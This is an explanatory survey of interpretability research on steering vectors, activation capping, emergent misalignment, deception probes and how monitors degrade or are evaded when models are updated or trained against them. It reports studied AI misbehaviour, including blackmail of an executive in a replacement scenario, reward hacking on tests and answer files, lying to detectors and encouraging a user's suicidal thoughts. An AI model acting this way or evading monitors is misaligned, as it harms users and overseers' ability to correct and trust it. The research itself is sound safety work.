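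Some concepts are also easier to steer than others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the difference in means works when the concept's direction lines up with the final step that converts activations into token scores. Across 24 groups of concepts and five models, a measure of this alignment correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. A model can also represent a concept in a way that no single direction captures, and simple steering then fails even though the information is present.

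The benchmark's results don't show which method is best for safety. Its users were not trying to override the correction. A hostile user can argue with an instruction in the prompt but cannot change the activations directly. Mentioning a bridge is also a much simpler change than becoming more honest.

### Persona vectors and steering during training

In 2025, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme published persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to hallucinate (state made-up information as fact). According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy*, the method needs only a clear definition of the trait. An automated process then prompts the model to show or suppress it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes how researchers calculate the direction. For each prompt,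 they average the activations over the words of each response and then over many responses. They take the difference between the two averages for each of five pairs of prompts, and average the five differences.

Developers can subtract such a vector while the model runs. The researchers also proposed adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering and compare to a vaccine. For example, fine-tuning on made-up facts can change the weights so that the model hallucinates more in general. If the added vector already pushes the model towards hallucination, training changes the weights less in that direction. Once the researchers remove the vector, the tendency to hallucinate largely disappears, while the model keeps more of what it learned.

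Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two approaches. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 facts about events after the end of its original training data, with 20 phrasings of each fact. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Both approaches could bring hallucination back to its original level, though at very different cost:

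| Version of the model | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, with steering at run time | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Steering at run time also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering did not. A model may not distinguish newly learned facts from invented ones, since both were absent from its original training, in which case a correction that suppresses one can also suppress the other.

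Chen and Arditi measured general ability but not whether the model still refused harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026). They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy and gradually increased the preventative steering. The table shows how often attacks from the HarmBench collection succeeded without steering and with the strongest steering, and how much of the unwanted trait remained.

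| Model | Trait | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering | Trait score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
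| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector had a much greater effect on refusals than on hallucination. Most of the change was an improvement, probably because the fine-tuning data had weakened refusals and steering partly prevented this. But the change was unintended, and the usual measurements would not have revealed it, since MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength increased and the answers remained coherent.

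For sycophancy, the result depended on the safety test. On Qwen2.5-14B, safety did not change on HarmBench, improved slightly on a second test, and worsened on a third, where the share of unsafe requests that the model answered rose from 42% to 59%.

Preventative steering also suppressed the traits less completely than in Chen and Arditi's experiment, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The training data also differed. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

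### Keeping a model in character

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to its ordinary character as a helpful assistant. They asked three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The result is the "assistant axis", and a high value on it means that the model is close to its default character.

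In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when users asked for help with code or writing. They drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama-3.3-70B eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. Answers close to the assistant end were very rarely harmful, but distance from it did not always mean harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from that end, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

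Because low values are the problem here, the researchers set a lower limit instead of an upper one:

h ← h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

If h·v is 2 and the limit τ is 5, the formula adds 3v and raises the value to 5. If h·v is 7, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, although τ is a lower limit. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values from their role-playing experiment, which is close to the average for the model's default answers. Changing one layer had little useful effect, so they changed eight neighbouring layers in Qwen3-32B and sixteen in Llama-3.3-70B.

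Researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tried to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a harmful role. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without intervention, the prompts succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of roughly 26–35%. The researchers chose which layers to cap and at what limit by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

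The researchers then replayed several of the conversations that had gone wrong, with capping in place. Llama-3.3-70B now identified the user's messages as signs of serious distress. Qwen3-32B no longer encouraged a user who believed he had awakened its consciousness. But the user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so the replays don't show how a person would have responded to the changed answers.

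Unlike adding a vector everywhere, capping leaves most ordinary activations unchanged, provided that the limit suits the input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set on English text do not transfer to other languages. Capping will change ordinary answers if the model's normal activations in another language lie below the English limit, and if they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

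### A feature behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In one example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

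Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of 2.1 million features inside the model before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active and steered the model with each one. Ten of them strongly influenced misalignment. The most influential, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona.

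Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. This is better evidence than a probe score alone, because changing the activation changed the behaviour in both directions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought the rate of misaligned answers in misaligned models almost back to its original level.

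The feature also worked as an early warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25–75%, depending on the type of data. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it, and a feature for an unknown problem would be much harder to find.

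Further training was a simple way to repair a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice, unrelated to the original problem, reduced them to 0.5%. A developer who can retrain a model may therefore have little need to steer it permanently. Wang and colleagues caution that other forms of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

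Steering is meant to correct misbehaviour, but it can also cause it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector built from a narrow task can make a model misbehave more broadly, as fine-tuning on such a task can. A vector that seems specific to one behaviour may therefore be changing the model's broader character.

### Agents and larger models

Most of these experiments used open-weight models that answered single questions. One exception is Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. The researchers found directions for emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". They tested these directions in a fictional workplace, where the model reads in company emails that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. An early version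 of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. IT Brief Australia reports that steering towards "desperate" raised this rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

The same two directions also affected reward hacking in programming tasks. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more, but in some cases its reasoning still looked calm and methodical, according to The Decoder. In those cases, a monitor that checked the text for signs of desperation would have found none. The experiments show that such directions influence behaviour in a large commercial model, but not that adding "calm" to every response would be a good safeguard. The scenarios were artificial, and an agent sometimes needs to treat a problem as urgent.

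Other researchers are developing steering methods for agents. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) concerns tool use, and *Agent MechSuits* (2026) concerns safety in long command-line sessions. Any harm steering does to ordinary work is especially important for agents because one bad step can spoil a whole task. The agents that Fayyazi and colleagues steered after each alarm completed fewer permitted tasks.

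A probe's score can also be used as part of the reward during training. In November 2026, Goodfire published a method that does this, which Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The company gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, but told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded only correct solutions, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire's method penalises a model when a probe detects reward hacking, and the company says this sharply reduces cheating. So far, it has tested the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest systems. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, training against a probe may also teach the model to evade it.

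### Side effects and resistance

Steering towards a harmless trait can weaken a model's refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. One of them, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, answered 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when they steered it towards "self-awareness". Combining this steering with a simple jailbreak raised the figure to 80%. Across all the models and traits, the effect of steering on the success rate of simple attacks ranged from a fall of 50% to a rise of 57%.

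The likely cause is overlap between directions. If a steering vector v has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to the refusal direction, adding αv also moves the activation along the refusal direction by

α × cos θ

At an angle of 80 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, cos θ is about 0.17. A push of 50 along v then moves the activation by almost 9 along the refusal direction. Researchers can remove the overlapping part from v before using it, but only for directions they already know about. Later layers may also combine concepts in ways that a single angle does not measure.

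The same vector can have different effects on different inputs. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues, which found that the effect of steering depends on the prompt and the steering strength, and a 2026 paper by Heyman and Vandeputte, which found large differences between layers and token positions. An average improvement may therefore hide prompts on which steering does nothing or makes the behaviour worse.

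Models also sometimes recover from steering while they are still writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to push models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. The researchers found 26 features that seemed to contribute, and switching them off reduced repeated attempts to answer by 25%. This resistance could protect a model against tampering with its activations, but it could also interfere with a safety correction.

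A model that notices steering may still be unable to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when they were being steered. The best detected 95.5% of cases involving concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms on unsteered responses. But the trained models were 4–25 percentage points more susceptible to steering on a test of factual knowledge. A model that notices steering could also treat it as a sign that it is being tested.

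Some researchers expect these problems to grow with model size. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports a small experiment that steered Gemma 3 models of different sizes toward calling a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector came from a single pair of words, "owl" and "hawk". Small models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. If this pattern is general, the range of steering strengths that change behaviour without damaging the model will shrink as models improve.

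Several people who replied to the post doubted that it is. The experiment used one of the simplest forms of steering, and vectors that act on more layers or come from more examples might work better. A specific, well-known fact may also be unusually hard to override, because a large model can store it redundantly across many layers. Character traits might be easier to change. The results of Lu and colleagues on a 70-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that steering still works on larger models, at least for broad tendencies. The post's author agreed that better methods might help, but pointed out that a safeguard would then depend on researchers continuing to find them.

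### Why steering is harder to deploy than a probe

As of late 2026, no major provider appears to have publicly documented using run-time steering as a safety control in production, though some may use it without saying so. Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration with no safety purpose. Lu and colleagues describe putting activation capping into production as an open challenge.

Adding a vector takes even less computation than running most probes, but steering is harder to test. A probe can run in shadow deployment because reading activations doesn't change the response. To test steering in the same way, a developer has to generate a second response for each sampled request, which roughly doubles the computation for those requests. In a long conversation, the developer also cannot know how the user would have replied to the steered version. For an agent, the developer needs a safe copy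 of the environment to see what the steered action would have done.

Mistakes in steering are also harder to contain. In a cascade, a later check can clear a harmless exchange that the probe has flagged. If steering makes a harmless answer slightly worse, the user receives the worse answer, and neither the user nor the developer may notice. Suppose again that 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. If steering is applied to every exchange and spoils 0.1% of the harmless answers, it damages about 1,000 exchanges to correct some of the 100. Conditional steering reduces this damage, but a developer who already has a reliable probe can also block the response or send it for review, and both are easier to check.

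Developers must also choose new steering vectors, layers and strengths for each new version of a model, then retest its abilities and refusals in every language it supports. Probes need recalibrating too, but a badly calibrated probe does not by itself change the model's answer. Steering can interfere with a probe that reads a later layer, because the probe's input no longer resembles the activations it was trained on.

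Providers control the training of their own models, so they can correct many problems before release and test the result once. Preventative steering fits this process better than run-time steering because the finished model runs without steering. Run-time steering is easier to justify before release, when distorted answers can't harm users. Investigators already use it in audits, for example to suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated.

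## How monitors hold up when inputs or models change

Probes, like steering vectors, can stop working when the inputs or the model change. A probe's weights stay the same after training, so it keeps measuring along the same direction even if that direction no longer separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Users may start uploading much longer documents, a shift that caused trouble for the Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues. Or developers may update the model, which changes the activations it computes for the same text. In both cases the probe still produces plausible scores, so a developer who doesn't retest it may not notice the problem.

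### Probes trained on other models' lies

A response is on-policy if the monitored model generated it and off-policy if a person or another model did. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers almost always train probes on synthetic data, often written by another model. A lie-detection probe trained on such off-policy data learns what happens inside a model when it reads a lie, but in use it has to recognise when the model is telling one.

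*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with linear probes on Llama and Qwen models. In its main dataset, an assistant knows a sensitive fact, such as a leak of the user's personal data, and either discloses or conceals it. People or other models wrote the original responses. For an on-policy version, the researchers had each Llama model write its own truthful and deceptive responses.

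Probes trained and tested on the original responses wrongly flagged less than 3% of truthful responses at a detection rate of 90%, in every model with more than 1 billion parameters. But at the highest detection rates, such a probe flagged more than half of the truthful on-policy responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding on-policy responses to the training data largely solved the problem. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the false positive rate was then about as low as on the original data, at detection rates up to 90%.

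The researchers had still told the models to lie. In a small additional test, they looked at lies the models told without instruction. The probes almost always scored an instructed lie above a truthful answer to the same prompt, but they were at or near chance on uninstructed lies, even after on-policy training. Some of the labels look doubtful. In one response labelled as a lie, the model told a religious leader that explosives had passed through its checks, the fact it was supposed to hide.

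Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied lies that came from training. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, produced 13 models with a hidden belief or habit that each model denied when asked. One model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it claims to have no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning shows that it holds the belief. The researchers found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most earlier models of this kind, so some earlier tests of lie detectors may not have involved lies.

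The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, so that chance is 0.5. Detectors that read activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50–0.65 on the lies from training. The best was a new probe trained on conversations that included a question about whether the model had lied. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The low scores may also partly reflect the training data, since the probes in *Telling FIBS* later did much better in the same setting.

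Cooney and colleagues also corrected a result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their deception probe detected at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. The probe's published code set the threshold incorrectly, an error that could not be seen from the probe's high AUROC. The corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

### New styles and subjects

A change in writing style alone can defeat a deception probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on clean test data, but according to the summary in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), changes of style reduced those for the largest model to chance. When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC was 0.979–0.983 on styles the probes had not seen.

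Changes of subject can make monitors even less reliable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on an unusual form of lying, which the paper calls expectation-inverted, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually scored the true statement as more deceptive than the false one. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on every dataset.

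A change in inputs may also show up only as a higher false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on the MASK benchmark and then tested them on their main dataset. At thresholds that caught 90% of lies, the detectors for Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful responses, while most detectors trained on the main dataset flagged less than 3%. The Llama detectors transferred much better, so a good result on one model family doesn't guarantee the same on another.

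In most of these cases, retraining on suitable examples restored performance, so the activations still contained the information. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge, where two standard types of probe failed and only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. The variety of training data seems to matter more than the amount. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* cites a study in which 10 examples per dataset worked as well as 800, while each additional dataset improved the probe. But developers can only add styles and subjects that they think of or have already seen in use.

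### When developers update the model

Providers regularly modify a model after training a monitor on it. They may quantize the model (store its numbers with less precision so that it is cheaper to run) or fine-tune it for a particular purpose. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) tested how such changes affect linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

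Duan trained probes for four targets: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse as opposed to harmless ones that resemble them. The probes read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different samples of the data. Duan then left the probes unchanged and applied twelve updates to the models:

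- Five updates quantized the model in different ways. Three of these were available only for Qwen.
- Three added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, after fine-tuning on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information.
- Three merged those same adapters into the model's main weights.
- One, known as QLoRA, trained an adapter for refusals on top of a quantized model.

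Each combination of model, target, update, layer and training sample counted as one test cell. The design had 2,880 cells, but some Gemma versions were missing, which left 2,520. All the remaining probes had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | Unusable |
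|---|---|---|---|
| General quantization (two methods) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (two methods) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little harm, probably because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights, not from how the provider served them. QLoRA looks worst, but Duan tested it only with refusal training, while the LoRA figure averages three kinds of training.

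The target mattered almost as much as the update. The next table combines all twelve updates, including the nearly harmless quantization.

| Target | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives | Large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
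| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

Probes for personal information degraded most, and 28.4% of them became unusable. They had started with the lowest AUROC, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly changed how the model handles personal information. But the refusal probes stayed comparatively stable after training on refusals, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it. The median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but at a false positive rate of 1% they missed about 12 more of every 100 positive cases.

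The 2,520 cells provide less evidence than 2,520 independent results would, because they come from two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs, and many differ only in the layer or the sample of training data. Duan acknowledges that the results may not apply to other models.

Damage was partly predictable from facts known before the update, such as the target, the layer, the type of update and the probe's initial quality. Duan trained standard machine-learning models to rank the cells by expected damage and compared them with simple averages over past results. For a type of update absent from the training data, the rank correlation with actual damage was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the averages. For a new language model, it was 0.67 compared with 0.64, so the trained models added little. A developer who could recheck only 30% of the cells would have found up to 38 percentage points more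 of the large drops by following the predicted order. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide what to check first, but not to replace checking.

The cheapest repair doesn't need labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix A that converts each new activation h′ into something close to the old one. The original probe then scores the converted activation:

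score = w·(Ah′) + b

In a separate test of 216 cells, 105 didn't need repair, and this method repaired the other 111. Duan's definition of a repair was lenient, since a probe had to regain only half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. But the two most damaged kinds of probe recovered almost completely. The probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Retraining also recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 cells. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly moved the information to a different direction without removing it.

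*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that some probes keep working after much larger changes to a model. It trained probes on four base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants. The probes remained about as accurate on the assistant versions and on versions trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These results are broadly consistent with Duan's, because the probes predicted whether a model should refuse a request and were tested on some of the same prompts as Duan's most stable monitor. The angle between the best directions in the old and new models was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, so developers have to test the probe itself.

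It may also be possible to design a probe for such changes from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts. The same texts may be similar in two models even if the models use different directions. When the researchers moved from one set of maths problems to another, the method raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753, and AUROC was still about 0.70 when the model changed too. On a different task the method gave no improvement over ordinary probes, and it worked less well when real conversations differed greatly from the reference texts.

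### Why training against a monitor can weaken it

Developers can also make a monitor less reliable by using it to train the model. A model that loses reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm may start to represent the concept along a different direction in its activations, as Astral Codex Ten warned. It can also learn to cheat in ways the monitor already misses, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, whether or not it is honest.

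Suppose that during training, cheating earns 3 points, honest work earns 1 point on average, and an alarm subtracts 3 points. If the monitor misses 10% of cheating at random, cheating earns only 0.3 points on average, less than honest work. But if the monitor always misses the same 10% of cheating methods, those methods earn the full 3 points and training makes them more common. The detection rate then falls far below the 90% measured before training. Research on deliberate evasion likewise finds that a fixed monitor is much weaker against inputs optimised to evade it than against ordinary inputs.

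In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a flaw that let it overwrite the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times. Most runs ended in reward hacking, even with a penalty from a probe or a language model acting as judge. Simulated monitors that made random errors in 10% or 30% of cases did as well or better, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

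The probe also became less reliable. By the end of training, its scores for the same text averaged 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the trained model's activations than with the original model's. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but tended to cause larger shifts in the scores. With the strongest penalty, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

### The case for using internal signals in training

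The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", since it may destroy a developer's means of checking the model. Under a related rule, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged in its own training when a monitor raises an alarm. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda says he doesn't know whether the technique would do more good than harm in the most capable models, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He sees no imminent risk, because he considers the technique too cumbersome for current training systems. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes the approach only as not obviously doomed.

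*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, provides the most direct evidence in favour. They trained the model mainly on probe scores, with a term that limited how far it could move from its original behaviour. When the probe stayed fixed, it stopped flagging answers, but the model kept giving harmful ones. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability.

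The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models. These had AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness (0.88–0.89 before training) and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). The models therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless text. But the main test used labeled examples of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't show that a probe would catch a model concealing new misbehaviour. Some of the reduction in harmfulness was also of doubtful value. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and the models often produced garbled text and rarely refused outright.

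Developers can also use the monitor to select training data instead of to set a penalty. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training, the activations didn't shift, although the model could still learn forms of cheating that the probe missed. In a medical chatbot experiment, this approach, combined with a lower alarm threshold and easier questions, cut sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points while performance fell by 1.2. It helped much less against made-up facts in biographies, where the probe caught 68% of the problem cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those the model produced as it learned to cheat.

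Hollinsworth and colleagues used a lie detector only to decide which responses needed a more careful reviewer. At a detection rate of 99%, 34% of responses from a 1-billion-parameter model contained undetected lies after training, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* used a probe to identify the training examples behind a harmful behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing them before retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the company also tried to reduce hallucination by using probe scores directly to reward models.

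Both sides' experiments suggest that a fixed probe makes a poor training target. An updated probe may remain trustworthy, but this is less certain because the favourable results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and behaviours the researchers could already label.

### Keeping a monitor working

Developers should retest every monitor after fine-tuning, but a quick check may be enough after quantization. The retest needs labeled harmful and harmless cases, and it should measure detection at the threshold the developer uses in practice. Keeping the old model, or at least its activations on a varied set of prompts, is also worthwhile because the label-free repair needs those activations.

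New test data should include recent traffic and responses from the current model, in as many styles and settings as possible. Developers may have to stage the harmful examples, but a probe that detects staged lies may miss spontaneous ones. Developers also have to keep some examples out of training to estimate the probe's performance accurately.

Thresholds need recalibrating even when a probe still ranks cases well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends recalibrating for every new dataset, and found that harmless prompts that sound harmful caused the most trouble. Each recalibration to a 5% false positive target requires at least 59 independent harmless cases.

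A developer who uses one monitor in training also needs others that are kept out of training, though even these may not be fully independent of the first. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

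## Interpretability in pre-release audits

In a pre-release audit, a team examines one model and has time to check its leads. If a tool's output suggests that the model is hiding something, investigators can reread the transcript, change the prompt, search the training data or try a second tool. They can therefore use methods that are too slow or too error-prone for a deployed monitor, which has to assess each exchange on its own, often within seconds.

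Like case reports in medicine, the published results describe in detail what investigators found in one model and how they explained it, but do not show how often the same methods would work on others. Many of the most detailed results come from Anthropic, which includes them in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In most cases, the company's researchers were examining its own models.

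### How a natural language autoencoder works

At the start of an audit, investigators often don't know what to look for, so they can't collect the labeled examples a probe needs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this situation that turns an activation into a short English description without needing labels.

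The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. They learn together by repeating four steps:

1. Researchers run text through the model under study and record the activation h for one token at one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
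3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a close match.

Both models therefore serve one objective, which is to make the average squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. If h̄ is the average activation, then

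FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation, h̄, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If the activations' average squared distance is 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Plain copies of the model were a poor starting point because the verbalizer had never received an activation from a later layer as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each text, and first trained both models on the resulting summaries. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The verbalizer thus learned its style, and perhaps some of its assumptions, from another model's guesses about how models work.

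### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote "harbour" whenever an activation represented deception, the reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activation perfectly, while a human reader would think the model was processing something about ships. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose.

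Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in their finished autoencoders. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. A private code would probably not have survived these changes.

Invented details are a more common problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced an explanation that named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text never mentions. The reconstructor may need little more than the general theme, so training barely penalizes the verbalizer for a wrong detail. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to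 use for checking individual claims.

Investigators can catch an invented chronicle by checking the original text, but they have no such record for checking a claim about the model's intentions. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check important conclusions with other methods.

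The description can also omit important information. At an FVE of 0.7, it does not account for 30% of the variation between activations. A plan to deceive could matter a great deal to an investigator but contribute very little to that variation.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. After training, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens of output. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, so investigators have to choose which passages of long agent sessions to read.

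### Unexpected Russian and a wrong calculator

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka did not seem to be the cause, because the method's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when investigators changed it to "champagne".

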